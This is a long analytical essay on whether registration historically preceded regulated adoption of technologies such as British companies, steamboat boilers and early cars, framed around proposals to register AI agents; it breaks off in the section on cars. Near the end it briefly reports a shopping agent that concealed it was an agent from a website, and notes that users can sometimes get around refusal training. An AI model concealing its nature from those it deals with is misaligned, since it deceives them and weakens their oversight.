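# Did identification and registration come before the regulated adoption of new technologies?

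## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Many countries require certain machines and people to carry a mark or number linked to a record. Cars have number plates and aircraft have registration marks. Banks keep proof of their customers' identities, and many drones broadcast an electronic identifier in flight. Legal scholars, and lately some governments, want something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools (such as sending an email or buying a plane ticket) with limited human direction. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, 2026).

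The case for such plans is partly historical. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites aircraft tail numbers and consumer product serial numbers. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) surveys the identification and registration systems that made market actors visible "throughout commercial history". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), has the longest list, which covers land, surnames, guilds, chartered companies, professions, cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings. Hadfield writes that registration is "a critical step in establishing regulatory oversight" for the last four.

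Lists like these can easily lead to a broader historical claim, that governments identified and registered new technologies first, that regulated adoption followed, and that AI agents should go through the same order. Regulated adoption means widespread use that the law permits on stated conditions, as distinct from use that the authorities merely tolerate or have not noticed. Hadfield's sentence is only about oversight, and a government can oversee a technology that hardly anyone uses or one that everybody took up long ago. Whether the broader claim holds depends first on how its terms are defined, and then on the dates of identification, registration and regulated adoption.

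### What a car carries

Identification is a mark, number or credential attached to a thing or person so that others can tell it apart, such as the plate on a car. (Americans call it a license plate, but it gives nobody permission to drive.) Registration means entering a thing or person, with a responsible owner, in an official or recognised record, such as the one that links a plate to the car's owner. Without that record, the plate is only a string of characters. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare their proposed agent identifier to a license plate for this reason. The identifier "would not mean much on its own", but someone dealing with the agent could ask the registry who is responsible for it.

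Traceability means getting from an act or an identifier to the person answerable for it. It can fail even when both the plate and the record exist. Broughel, in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, gives the example of a bank account opened under a false identity. The account has a documented owner, but no such person exists to be held accountable.

A licence, such as a driver's licence, is permission to operate that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Drivers today usually have to pass a test to get one, but a licence that anyone can buy for a fee is still a licence, so the first licence and the first test can be years apart. Certification is a finding by an authority or an approved body that a machine's design or the product itself meets a safety standard, as when a regulator approves a car model's brakes and lights.

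A number plate can help a victim find the owner, but the owner may have no money to pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance, a legal duty to hold cover for harm to other people, solves that problem. Hadfield accepts that AI agents would need assets or insurance, as well as an entry in a register, if the law let them sue and be sued in their own name. The top tier of Werbach's scheme likewise requires a surety bond, a sum that a third party guarantees against claims.

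Customer identification, or KYC ("know your customer"), is the duty of a bank or payment firm to establish who its customer is. When someone buys a car, it applies only if they take out a loan. The state makes the private firm a gatekeeper, which must check who someone is before dealing with them. The duty covers only some transactions. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a comparable duty for any business that deals with an AI agent.

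Real schemes mix these categories. Hadfield defines registration as a requirement that a person or thing "be known to a government agency of some kind" to take part legally. In the register that Hadfield and two co-authors proposed for the most advanced AI models, a developer would disclose facts about a model and would not have to pass any test. But the government could suspend an entry, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using a model without checking that its entry was valid. The scheme would therefore work as registration when a model is entered and as licensing afterwards. When someone cites the history of car plates in favour of such a scheme, it matters whether that history supports the registration part or the licensing part.

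The same confusion appears in objections to registration. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a firm that helped build Estonia's digital government, complained in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) that registration alone would not make an agent secure. That is correct, just as registering a car does not make its brakes work. Ansper wanted strong authentication and a way for the agent to sign, at the level of a national ID card. Those are security standards, and a register can exist with or without them.

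### Three readings of "precede"

The claim that identification preceded adoption might mean only that the plates came first. It might mean that the plates led people, courts or legislators to accept the technology sooner or more fully than they otherwise would have. Or it might mean that they would not have accepted it without the plates.

People who cite precedents move between different kinds of claims. In the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal made a causal claim when he credited digital identities, along with digital signatures and the country's data-exchange system, with making Estonia "faster, simpler and more secure". *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes a claim of necessity, that even credit rating agencies "could not function without legally defined identity and registration regimes".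 Looking up which came first is not enough to check either claim.

An invented example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose small steam launches appear on a lake in year 1. In year 3 the town orders every owner to paint a number on the hull, because the harbourmaster wants to collect mooring fees. Few passengers come because boilers sometimes burst. In year 10 the town begins boiler inspections, and within two summers the boats are full. In year 12 the council lets them run after dark, which residents had opposed for a decade. The hull numbers came about nine years before mass use.

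A second, hypothetical lake has the same boats, the same kind of passengers and the same inspections from year 10, but its hulls are never numbered. The boats there fill with passengers just as fast, and night running begins in the same year. So although the hull numbers on the first lake came before acceptance, they did not cause it and were not necessary for it.

If the first lake had instead filled up in year 5, because passengers could report a reckless skipper by number, and the second had not filled up until year 10, numbering would have been a cause. It would still not have been necessary, since the second lake filled up with inspection alone.

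The three readings need different evidence. Dates can show whether identification came before regulated adoption. Showing that it caused adoption requires a comparison, such as between two states that introduced plates at different times, or at least some sign that the people withholding acceptance (insurers, juries, frightened neighbours) changed their minds because of the register. The claim that identification was necessary is the easiest to refute, because a single technology that reached regulated mass use without compulsory identification would disprove the general version. If the claim is narrower, for example that identification is necessary for machines that can leave the scene of an accident, only a machine of that kind could disprove it.

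### What counts as adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write on AI policy, divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, summarises innovation as turning the invention into a useful tool, and diffusion as the wider social process by which large numbers of people take it up. Questions about registration need a slightly different division, because adoption can mean first use, mass use, or legal permission for a contested use.

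A contested use is a particular use of a technology that people object to. Few people object to a drone flying over its owner's field, but more object to one flying over a crowd or out of its pilot's sight. A legislature may allow flights over fields for years before it allows flights over crowds. A register can easily come after a technology's first use, but before its mass use and long before the contested use is permitted. In that case, the claim that registration came first is false if it means before first use, but true if it means before mass use or before permission for the contested use.

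AI agents are already in use, so a register set up now could only come before some later stage of adoption. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that requests from agents rose by more than 1,700%. Whether a register could still come before the contested use is more open. Hadfield notes that the agents available in mid-2025 had to stop for the user to type in a name and card details before any purchase, whereas developers are aiming at agents that work for days on a user's behalf. A legislature might want to set conditions on agents that sign contracts and hire people without anyone confirming each step.

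The phrase "regulated adoption" also poses a problem, because a duty to register is itself a legal condition on use. If cars are already common in a country and its only car law requires plates, regulated adoption begins the day that law takes effect, so registration cannot come after it. The claim is then true by definition. To test the claim, we have to date the other legal conditions separately and date the spread of the technology without reference to the law.

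### Seven dates

A fair test therefore needs the following for each technology:

1. First public use, meaning on a road, in shared airspace or with ordinary customers rather than in a workshop.
2. First compulsory identification. A maker's serial number does not count unless the law demands it, and if the record of owners began later than the mark, that gap matters too.
3. First operator licence, with or without a test.
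4. First competence test for operators, or first safety certification of the machine.
5. First compulsory insurance, or first special liability rule (one that makes an owner pay without proof of fault, for instance).
6. Mass use.
7. Legal permission for the contested use.

The dates for registration and adoption have to be from the same place. Comparing a French license plate rule with American sales figures can't show which came first in either country. The day a legal duty took effect is a better guide than the day a parliament voted for it.

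Mass use has no natural threshold. Either one household in ten or one in two is defensible, and if the order of events depends on which is used, that order is weak evidence. Some statutes will also have introduced number plates, licences and a liability rule on the same day, and dates cannot separate the effects of those measures.

### Which technologies, and which years

Hadfield's list illustrates registration, so it includes only things that ended up with a register. It reasonably shows that registers are an ordinary tool of government, but it is close to worthless as evidence that registration leads to adoption, because it could not include a technology that did well without a register.

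A list of registered technologies that succeeded can't show whether registration helped. Suppose governments registered 10 of 30 risky new technologies early, and 8 of those 10 went on to wide and lawful use. If 16 of the other 20 did too, the success rate is 80% in both groups, though an advocate could still cite the 8 as evidence. Comparing the rates requires counting both successes and failures, with and without a register. The 2 registered failures are probably the hardest to find, because people rarely cite a technology that was registered and still failed. Even a difference in the rates could mislead, since governments may register the most dangerous technologies first, which would make registration look less helpful than it is.

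Cases outside the usual list are easy to find. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine website, as an example of useful identification. They add in a footnote that HTTPS became the norm without centralised enforcement, through awareness of its security benefits and advocacy by browser makers, search engines and others. Email runs on an open protocol, and according to Broughel, filtering by the handful of companies that handle most inboxes brought spam under control. A sceptic who collects only examples like these is also choosing cases to fit a conclusion.

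Dates can mislead as badly as the choice of cases. Number plates, owner records, driver's licences, approved designs and insurance policies now come together, but they may not have been introduced together. Chan and colleagues describe an aircraft's tail number as linked to the aircraft's incident and maintenance history, but this describes aviation today. One has to check whether the first marks on the first aircraft were linked to any such records.

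The purpose of a register can also change. Hadfield's own account draws on James Scott's idea that a state must make what it governs "legible", and in it early land records served the tax collector. Land records now let owners borrow against their property, but it does not follow that anyone created the first ones for that purpose. Guilds and chartered companies also kept rolls of their members, which controlled who could enter a trade and helped divide the gains between members and ruler. A guild's roll may well be older than wide participation in its trade, but part of its purpose was to keep people out, so it would be odd to count it as registration opening the way to adoption.

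## The case that registration comes first

Hadfield's historical argument starts with taxes. A ruler who wants to tax land has to know where each plot lies and who owes the tax, whereas villagers who share a pasture by custom don't need to record either. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used "legibility" to mean how far a state can see and record what it governs. Following Scott, Hadfield describes how officials replaced local knowledge of who used which land with maps of fixed plots, each with a responsible taxpayer. Tax rolls work better if people keep the same names, so states also imposed surnames. The Qin rulers in China did this from the fourth century BCE, European states more than a thousand years later, and colonial governments imposed surnames on the peoples they ruled. Governments also began to record births, marriages, deaths and land transfers.

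Hadfield then follows registers through guilds and chartered companies to the modern professions, which began using them to punish members as well as to keep outsiders out. A medical board, for example, can strike a doctor off its register. Registers of products, such as cars and pesticides, came later.

Hadfield concludes from this history that states and courts can deal only with what they can name, so a register gives legislators a base for later rules. The first claim is a little too strong, since police can arrest someone whose name they don't know and customs officers can seize goods that are not on any list. But it is hard to tax someone every year, or to punish a second offence more heavily than the first, without a record of who they are.

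Scott's book supports the view that states make things legible before they govern them closely. It gives much less support to the idea that the people states governed accepted something new because it was on a register. Much of the book, subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, concerns the damage that states did once they had simplified what they governed.

### Registering before anyone agrees on the risk

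According to Hadfield, older AI systems needed no register of their own because each came from a known company and did one job, such as sorting tumours or credit applicants. Large general-purpose models are different because people can build almost anything on them, nobody can fully predict what they will do, and most of the knowledge about them stays inside the companies that make them. Leading researchers also disagree about the danger, and Hadfield asks whom governments should believe. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks this is ridiculous.

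In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers confidentially tell a government office the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models, while keeping the models themselves. The duty would begin near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Hadfield later explained that this threshold marked the limit of governments' knowledge and was not an estimate of where the danger began. Officials would not have to decide beforehand whether any further rules were needed, and the disclosures would help them make that decision.

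Probably the best argument for registering early is that a legislature may wait a long time for experts to agree on the risk, and only the companies have some of the facts that could settle the matter. But the proposal also needs some agreement about risk. The 2023 version would have made it unlawful for anyone, not only commercial buyers, to use an unregistered large model, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to accept such a ban.

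The three authors also expected a register to help separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. But the register would list only developers who complied, so a government would still need another way to find the rest.

The essay calls registration "a familiar feature of modern legal systems", citing companies, securities brokers, firms that handle nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It describes registration as an "important foundational step" where a government later wants licensing. Its closing statement that "the wise and legitimate governance of AI begins with registration" is advice about what to do first with AI. The essay doesn't say whether nuclear firms or pathogen laboratories had to register before their fields grew.

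### How a register is supposed to work

The first mechanism is the lawsuit. A plaintiff generally has to name the defendant and deliver legal papers to them. An American company has to register its name and an agent to accept such papers, so an unhappy customer doesn't need to track down the shareholders. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asks whom a buyer could sue if an AI agent made off with a deposit. The buyer might eventually find the person who set the agent going, but people enforce their rights less often when doing so is expensive. On this view, a register helps mainly by making tracing cheap, even where it was already possible.

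The second mechanism is gatekeeping. Employers have to check that a new worker is allowed to work, and banks have to check that a company is registered before opening an account for it. Hadfield wants anyone who deals with an AI agent to check its registration in the same way, which she calls "a minimal first step". The state would then need fewer inspectors, and foreign developers would have to register if they wanted domestic customers.

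Revocation depends on those checks. If buyers must confirm that a registration is still valid, perhaps every time they send a request to a model, a regulator can stop most of the model's business by suspending one entry. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It works only on buyers who check the register, because others won't notice that the entry has been suspended.

Werbach also expects registration to help businesses insure AI agents. A register would hold the information that insurers need to price cover, and Werbach predicts a self-sustaining cycle that "does not depend on government mandates". Since many businesses won't use something they can't insure, Werbach comes closer than Hadfield to saying that registration would lead to wider use. But this is a forecast. Werbach's historical survey covers company registration, business numbers and securities identifiers, and the familiar examples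 of securities identifiers came long after trading began. American banks introduced the CUSIP number for stocks and bonds in the 1960s, when people had been trading shares for centuries. The Legal Entity Identifier, a worldwide code for firms that trade in financial markets, was a response to the 2008 financial crisis.

Most of this would work just as well if the register came late. A court can serve papers on a company that registered in its fiftieth year of business. The one good argument for starting early comes from *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) and concerns AI agents that can copy themselves. If an agent registers late, the register has no record of who authorised its earlier actions, and every unregistered copy adds to the number of agents outside the system. That is a reason to register AI agents soon, whether or not registration came first for cars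 or companies.

### Who claims that it came first

Hadfield's 2026 claim is only about oversight. *An Economy of AI Agents*, which Hadfield co-wrote, goes further and calls the registration of births and deaths, together with identity systems, "a precondition for individuals to access the legal system", though that claim is about people today. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who takes registration and five other layers, among them financial responsibility and suspension, from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. The abstract presents the six as parts of one design, without indicating which came first in any of those industries.

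Blycha and colleagues make the strongest version of this case. They call registration "the ordinary method by which the state recognises a new class of actor". They write that, until registered, a company can't trade, a vehicle can't use a public road, and a ship can't lawfully make an international voyage. They also argue that uncertainty about liability is slowing the use of AI, so a country without a system like theirs will probably have a smaller economy than it otherwise would. They accept that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of registration.

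If these statements are about history, they amount to the broad claim that registration comes before regulated adoption. But they are in the present tense, and the laws cited are Australian statutes from 2001 and 2006, which are not evidence about the first companies or vehicles. The statement about companies is too broad even for today, since a sole trader or an ordinary partnership can do business without forming a registered company.

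Some supporters of identifying AI agents put registration second. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says that large collective enterprises first "outran the law's ability to name a responsible entity", and that the law then responded with the registered corporation. Hadfield works out the example of company registration most fully, and the British dates are clear enough to check which order is right.

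### British companies before the register

A joint-stock company raises money by selling transferable shares to many investors. Parliament passed the Bubble Act in 1720. According to *Political Economy, Interest Groups, Legal Institutions* (Harris 1997), nobody in England could lawfully form such a company for the next 105 years without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A royal charter was a licence, because the Crown could refuse it. There was no general register of companies.

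Businesses grew anyway. Most manufacturers did without joint-stock companies. Bubb, in *Choosing the Partnership*, notes that firms in the industries most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution were "overwhelmingly partnerships", in which a few owners shared the profits and were each liable for the debts. Other businesses eventually found a way round the Act. *Mr Morice is said to appear at the head* describes how a London merchant who tried to set up a slave-trading company in 1720 asked five legal experts for loopholes. He gave up, but over the following decades lawyers developed a form of company with tradable shares and no charter.

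Such companies were common by the time Britain had a register. AHDS History's *Constructing the Company* documents a database of 514 British and Irish joint-stock companies from 1720 to 1844, some with a charter or an act and some without. The historians who built it estimated that its 452 English and Scottish companies were at most a third of all those formed in the two countries, which implies a total of at least 1,350 or so. (Many of them failed, so far fewer existed at any one time.)

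Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 then created a central register for England, Wales and Ireland, and let companies incorporate by registering, which made them legal persons separate from their members. New companies with more than 25 members had to register. Limited liability came with a separate act in August 1855, almost eleven years later. Shareholders could still lose what they had put in, but the company's creditors couldn't take their houses.

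The first date counts against the idea that registration came before adoption, because more than a thousand companies had formed, and Britain had gone through much of its Industrial Revolution, before the register opened. British company law also moved from a licence that the state could refuse to registration open to anyone who filled in the forms and paid the fee. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly describe the opposite order, with registration as a light first step that can lead to licensing.

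The second date fits Hadfield's argument better. Registration did come first if we treat limited liability as the contested use, because it left creditors to bear losses that partners would have had to pay. Registration also came first in an earlier, smaller case. According to the Insolvency Service's *Part 2 History of Companies in the British isles*, an 1837 act let the Crown grant limited liability to a business association only after its members had registered a deed of partnership.

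It is harder to show that the register led Parliament to grant limited liability. It may have, since a lender who can't pursue the shareholders will want to know what kind of company it is dealing with. But Parliament might have passed both acts, in the same order, simply because it had become friendlier to companies over those years. Nor was a register strictly necessary for limited liability. Neither act applied to Scotland, where a court had recognised limited liability for shareholders in the middle of the eighteenth century, although by the 1850s lawyers doubted that the decision was good law. The significance of 1855 is also disputed. Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, rejects the usual view that limited liability became dominant with the acts of the mid-nineteenth century.

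Historians also disagree about how much the lack of easy incorporation mattered. Some, including Harris, think it held the economy back. If they are right, the 1844 act probably helped companies to spread, though the gain may have come from the new legal form rather than the list of names. Bubb's title suggests that manufacturers chose partnerships because partnerships suited them. In that case, registration would have made little difference to the firms at the centre of the Industrial Revolution.

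The company case most strongly supports Hadfield's point about lawsuits. An unincorporated company was not a legal person, so someone with a claim against it might have to sue all its members together, and there could be hundreds. Incorporation by registration gave the claimant one defendant with a recorded name and address. Companies had caused this problem for decades before Parliament dealt with it.

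Someone could still defend the stronger claim by arguing that a company in the modern sense doesn't exist until it registers. This idea is central for Werbach, who treats registration as the act that creates a new kind of legal entity. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, likewise accepts that law, and not only private contract, constitutes a corporation. But under this definition of a company, registration has to come first. Cars and AI agents exist whether or not anyone registers them, and in that respect they resemble the unregistered companies of the eighteenth century more than the corporations that came after 1844.

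## The case that use comes first and other institutions earn acceptance

British investors formed more than a thousand companies before the country had a general company register. Critics of early registration think that new technologies usually spread before they are registered too, and they make three arguments, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that governments register a technology once it has hurt people, crowded a public space or become worth taxing. The second is that liability, insurance, technical standards and better engineering lead people to accept a technology, while a register mostly keeps records. The third is that early registration and licensing make it expensive to enter a market, which protects the firms already in it.

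### Rules that followed harm

In 1552 the English Parliament began to require licences for alehouses because of the "abuses and disorders" in them, so people were clearly drinking there already. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, cites the act in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Taxes also tend to follow use, because a ruler gains little by taxing land that nobody farms yet. *Hands Off the Wheel* describes how crowding by horses, bicycles, cars and pedestrians had made city streets quite dangerous by the early 1900s, and how cars attracted attention as the newest arrivals.

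American steamboats are a better-documented case. Their boilers often exploded, but no state had an inspection law until Alabama passed one in 1826. By then, 41% of all the steamboats built were wrecks, according to a calculation in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Louisiana, Kentucky and other states passed similar laws, but these covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect.

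Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe how Congress reacted to steamboat disasters. In 1824 an explosion on the Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbour, and a bill that followed soon failed in the House. In 1830 about 60 people died on the Helen McGregor near Memphis. The government paid for research, but Congress passed no law. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation. By 1837, the year before that law, passengers and crew were travelling about 550 million miles a year on the western rivers, eleven times as far as in 1825.

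But these were inspection laws, a form of certification. A federal law of 1793 already provided for enrolling vessels in the coastal and river trade, so steamboats joined a register that Congress had set up for sailing ships. Steamboats are therefore good evidence that safety rules follow use, but not that registration does.

### What made boilers safer

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that steamboat boiler explosions discredited the idea that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe, and that increasingly effective federal regulation took its place. Langlois and colleagues doubt that the old system was failing. They measured explosions against the distance people travelled and found that steamboats had been getting safer from the start. Averaged over each period, their yearly figures for explosions per mile fell by about 80% between 1825–29 and 1847–51, before Congress passed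 its second safety law in 1852. By their rough comparison, boiler explosions killed people at about the same rate per mile as cars did for most of the twentieth century, and travellers accepted the risk in both cases.

Much of the improvement came from routine engineering work. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fires burning to save time, so the water level fell and the heat weakened the exposed metal. A separate pump, called the doctor, could feed the boilers while the boat was at the dock. It came into wide use shortly before 1852, as did better glass gauges for checking the water level.

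The government's research money went to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, whose team blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. Few people on the rivers knew of this until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the study. Langlois and colleagues suggest that research like this may have done more for safety than regulation.

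They may be underrating the 1852 law. The average explosion rate fell by roughly another 73% between 1847–51 and 1853–57, and they themselves credit the law with a dramatic initial effect. The law also required steam gauges, so in this case regulation helped spread the better equipment. But neither the pumps nor the research depended on a register of boats.

British factories managed with even less help from the state. According to *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, boiler explosions killed many people in the middle of the century and prompted inquiries and frequent demands for action, but never led to regular government inspection of boilers on land, although Parliament did pass laws for passenger steamships and trains. After a severe explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association to prevent more, and boiler insurance developed from such efforts.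 In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866. It had good reason to inspect boilers because it had to pay for explosions, and Design World credits its inspectors with setting high standards for building and inspecting boilers.

The boiler case is probably the best evidence that a dangerous machine can spread without state registration. It is weaker evidence about acceptance, because the factory owner chose the boiler and the workers had to work near it.

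### Whom to sue and what to insure

Supporters of registration can reply that the victim of an AI agent may not know whom to sue, whereas a worker injured by a factory boiler did, because the boiler stood on its owner's premises. In an abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability (where the victim doesn't have to prove fault), against three kinds of deployment. In the first, one firm builds and runs the agent. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known, and in the third, neither can be identified. All five doctrines fail in the third case because there is nobody to hold responsible.

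This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to rely on lawsuits alone, but the problem it identifies is narrow. Courts can handle cases where they know which firm is behind the software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Nobody had to register the chatbot first, and people who run agents anonymously are the least likely to register them, so the reply also depends on gatekeepers.

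The reply to the insurance argument is Werbach's point that insurers need records. Hartford's history suggests that insurers can also collect the information themselves by making inspection a condition of the policy. Inspecting an AI agent would be harder, because its developer can update it overnight and its user can copy it. A shared record of incidents would also help a new insurer with no claims history of its own. So a register might well make AI insurance cheaper, but boiler insurance offers little evidence that insurers need one to start.

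### The cost of entry

Wheeler argues against licensing AI from his experience running the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. A licence keeps out everyone who doesn't have one. Broadcast licences originally came with expectations of fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry got these weakened or removed while keeping its licences. The licences made their holders rich, and the holders used the resulting political power to protect themselves. Wheeler therefore distrusts the proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. He thinks such licences would be a "golden ticket" for the large companies that received them.

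Spectrum is at least scarce, because radio signals interfere with each other. Many AI models, by contrast, are free to download, and Wheeler expects people to use them without a licence. The FCC already has trouble with pirate radio. One station it closed consisted of an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

Wheeler's Brookings essay calls for standards of behaviour for all AI and a new federal agency to enforce them. One model is the FCC's rules for electronic devices, which required even a talking Tickle Me Elmo doll to meet limits on its radio signal. A newcomer can in principle pass this kind of certification as easily as an established firm.

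But certification can be expensive too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market in the United States was $985 million. It also cites a 2015 White House report that found that licensing an occupation reduces employment in it. The evidence on licensing is mixed, since other research found that service quality improved when states licensed previously unregulated health care jobs.

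Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make a broader argument about the harm caused by delay in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They note that more than 278,000 people died in American traffic from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills on driverless cars, though they accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. The example doesn't fit the entry-cost objection very well, because the bills would have created a national framework for evaluating driverless cars, so the delay was partly a delay in regulation.

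The historian Lee Vinsel argues in *Moving Violations* that regulation shaped the car from the beginning and encouraged innovation by bringing technical experts together, according to a summary by Legal History Blog (2020). The summary mentions rules on speed, safety, emissions and fuel economy, so it gives little support to the idea that number plates helped.

Supporters of registration can also reply that registering is much cheaper than qualifying for a licence. That is true as long as the register stays simple and covers few firms, but a narrow register misses a lot. Blycha and colleagues note that the European Union's registration duty covers only some high-risk AI systems, which probably leaves out most AI agents. Guha and colleagues warn that legislators tend to combine registration with harsher measures, and that an onerous register would favour large developers just as a licence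 would.

### What each tool would need

In 2023, Guha and colleagues asked whether four popular ideas for regulating AI would work in the United States. One of the group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote that year's proposal for a national registry with Hadfield and O'Reilly, so the two sides overlap. Guha and colleagues are cautious partly because of a panic in 2010 over synthetic biology, when people feared that amateurs would build dangerous pathogens at home. The predicted disasters had not happened by the time the group wrote.

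For disclosure to work, developers must be able to collect the facts they publish about their systems, and officials must be able to check them. Disclosure helps most when people can use the information to make a decision. It can also backfire. One study found that petrol stations competed less after they had to disclose their prices, because disclosure made it easier for them to coordinate.

Registration needs a rule for deciding which models to include. The amount of computing power used in training is fairly easy to measure, but it may be a bad guide to danger because developers keep getting better results from smaller models. A register also needs staff to check what developers submit. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, but almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials have avoided punishing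 anyone. The number of models could also be a problem, since Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, already had more than 120,000 in 2023.

Still, Guha and colleagues call registration "critical infrastructure" for reporting incidents, because officials need to know whether two reports concern the same system. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements took effect. This suggests that registers can change behaviour as well as record it, though the evidence concerns honest reporting rather than public acceptance of a new technology.

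Licensing needs everything that registration needs, plus a standard for granting and revoking licences. Crash tests work because engineers know what common car accidents look like, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose AI model when it is released. Developers also update their models often, so officials would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Licensing is easier for AI with a single purpose. By October 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995.

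Auditing needs agreed standards and independent auditors. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, but twice delayed enforcing it after receiving many comments and questions about what an audit had to include. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American accounting had no standard rules until the twentieth, when regulators made audits compulsory for public companies after the crash of 1929.

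### Controls in the software

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think that rules made for human agents work poorly for software, because software lacks the fear of dismissal or lawsuits that may make a human agent behave well. But an AI agent usually acts on other companies' systems through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the company that provides the API decides which requests to accept.

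They imagine a historian who asks an agent to buy a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, and the cheapest copy now costs $24 million. (Something like this happened on Amazon with a book about flies.) The agent tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. For smaller mistakes, the historian could set up an alert or ask for a chargeback, which reverses a payment. Similarly, an agent following instructions to phone in bomb threats would need a calling service, and the common ones require an account.

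Jonathan Zittrain, another legal scholar, has argued for a sort of licence plate for AI agents. Desai and Riedl reply in a footnote that bad actors would ignore the requirement and that such a law might never pass. Yet their controls also rely heavily on identification. The company running the calling service wants to know whose account it is, and the card company has to know its customer. Desai and Riedl reject a public requirement to label agents but accept that companies need to trace users.

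Desai and Riedl's argument is strongest for purchases, where several firms stand to lose money if something goes wrong. A credit limit doesn't help someone an agent defames. To prevent harms like defamation, they rely mainly on training models to refuse harmful requests, and they admit that a determined user can sometimes get around this training. They also accept that agents are learning to use a screen and keyboard as a person would, which lets them use websites without a special interface. Website owners may then want to know when a visitor is an agent. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent had concealed that it was an agent. Desai and Riedl themselves want developers to build agents that disclose what they are.

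### Four points in dispute

Supporters and critics of early registration disagree about the following:

1. **The order of events.** Dates can settle much of this, as long as nobody counts safety rules as registration.
2. **Whether registration caused acceptance.** Better engineering, insurance or plain usefulness may have won people over instead.
3. **Whether the usual examples are representative.** Factory boilers spread in Britain without state inspection, and other technologies have spread without any register at all.
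4. **Whether the record carries over to software.** Blycha and colleagues point to agents that copy themselves, and Desai and Riedl to companies that can refuse an agent's requests. Neither argument depends much on what happened with cars, and both could be right about different agents.

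## Cars: early number plates, late driving tests

The order of events is easier to check for cars than for companies, because the laws have exact dates and officials began counting vehicles early. New York made owners put their initials on their cars in 1901, and Britain introduced number plates in 1904, when very few people in either place owned a car. Driving tests mostly came much later. Britain didn't test ordinary drivers until 1935, and several American states waited until the 1950s.

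### New York opens its roads

New York's law of 25 April 1901 was the first American state law to require something like a number plate. Owners had to register with the state and display their initials on the back of the car, in letters at least three inches high. The state didn't supply the letters. Some owners fixed metal house letters to leather or wood, and others painted them straight onto the car (Fabry, 2016, *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates*).

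The New York Tribune reported that motorists were "rejoicing" at the new law. Until then, local authorities had made their own rules for cars, which differed from place to place, and many favoured people driving horses. The new law stopped local authorities from banning cars, even on roads they controlled, and from setting speed limits below 8 miles an hour in cities or 15 in the country. The Tribune later wrote that one aim of the law was to protect motorists from harassing local rules.

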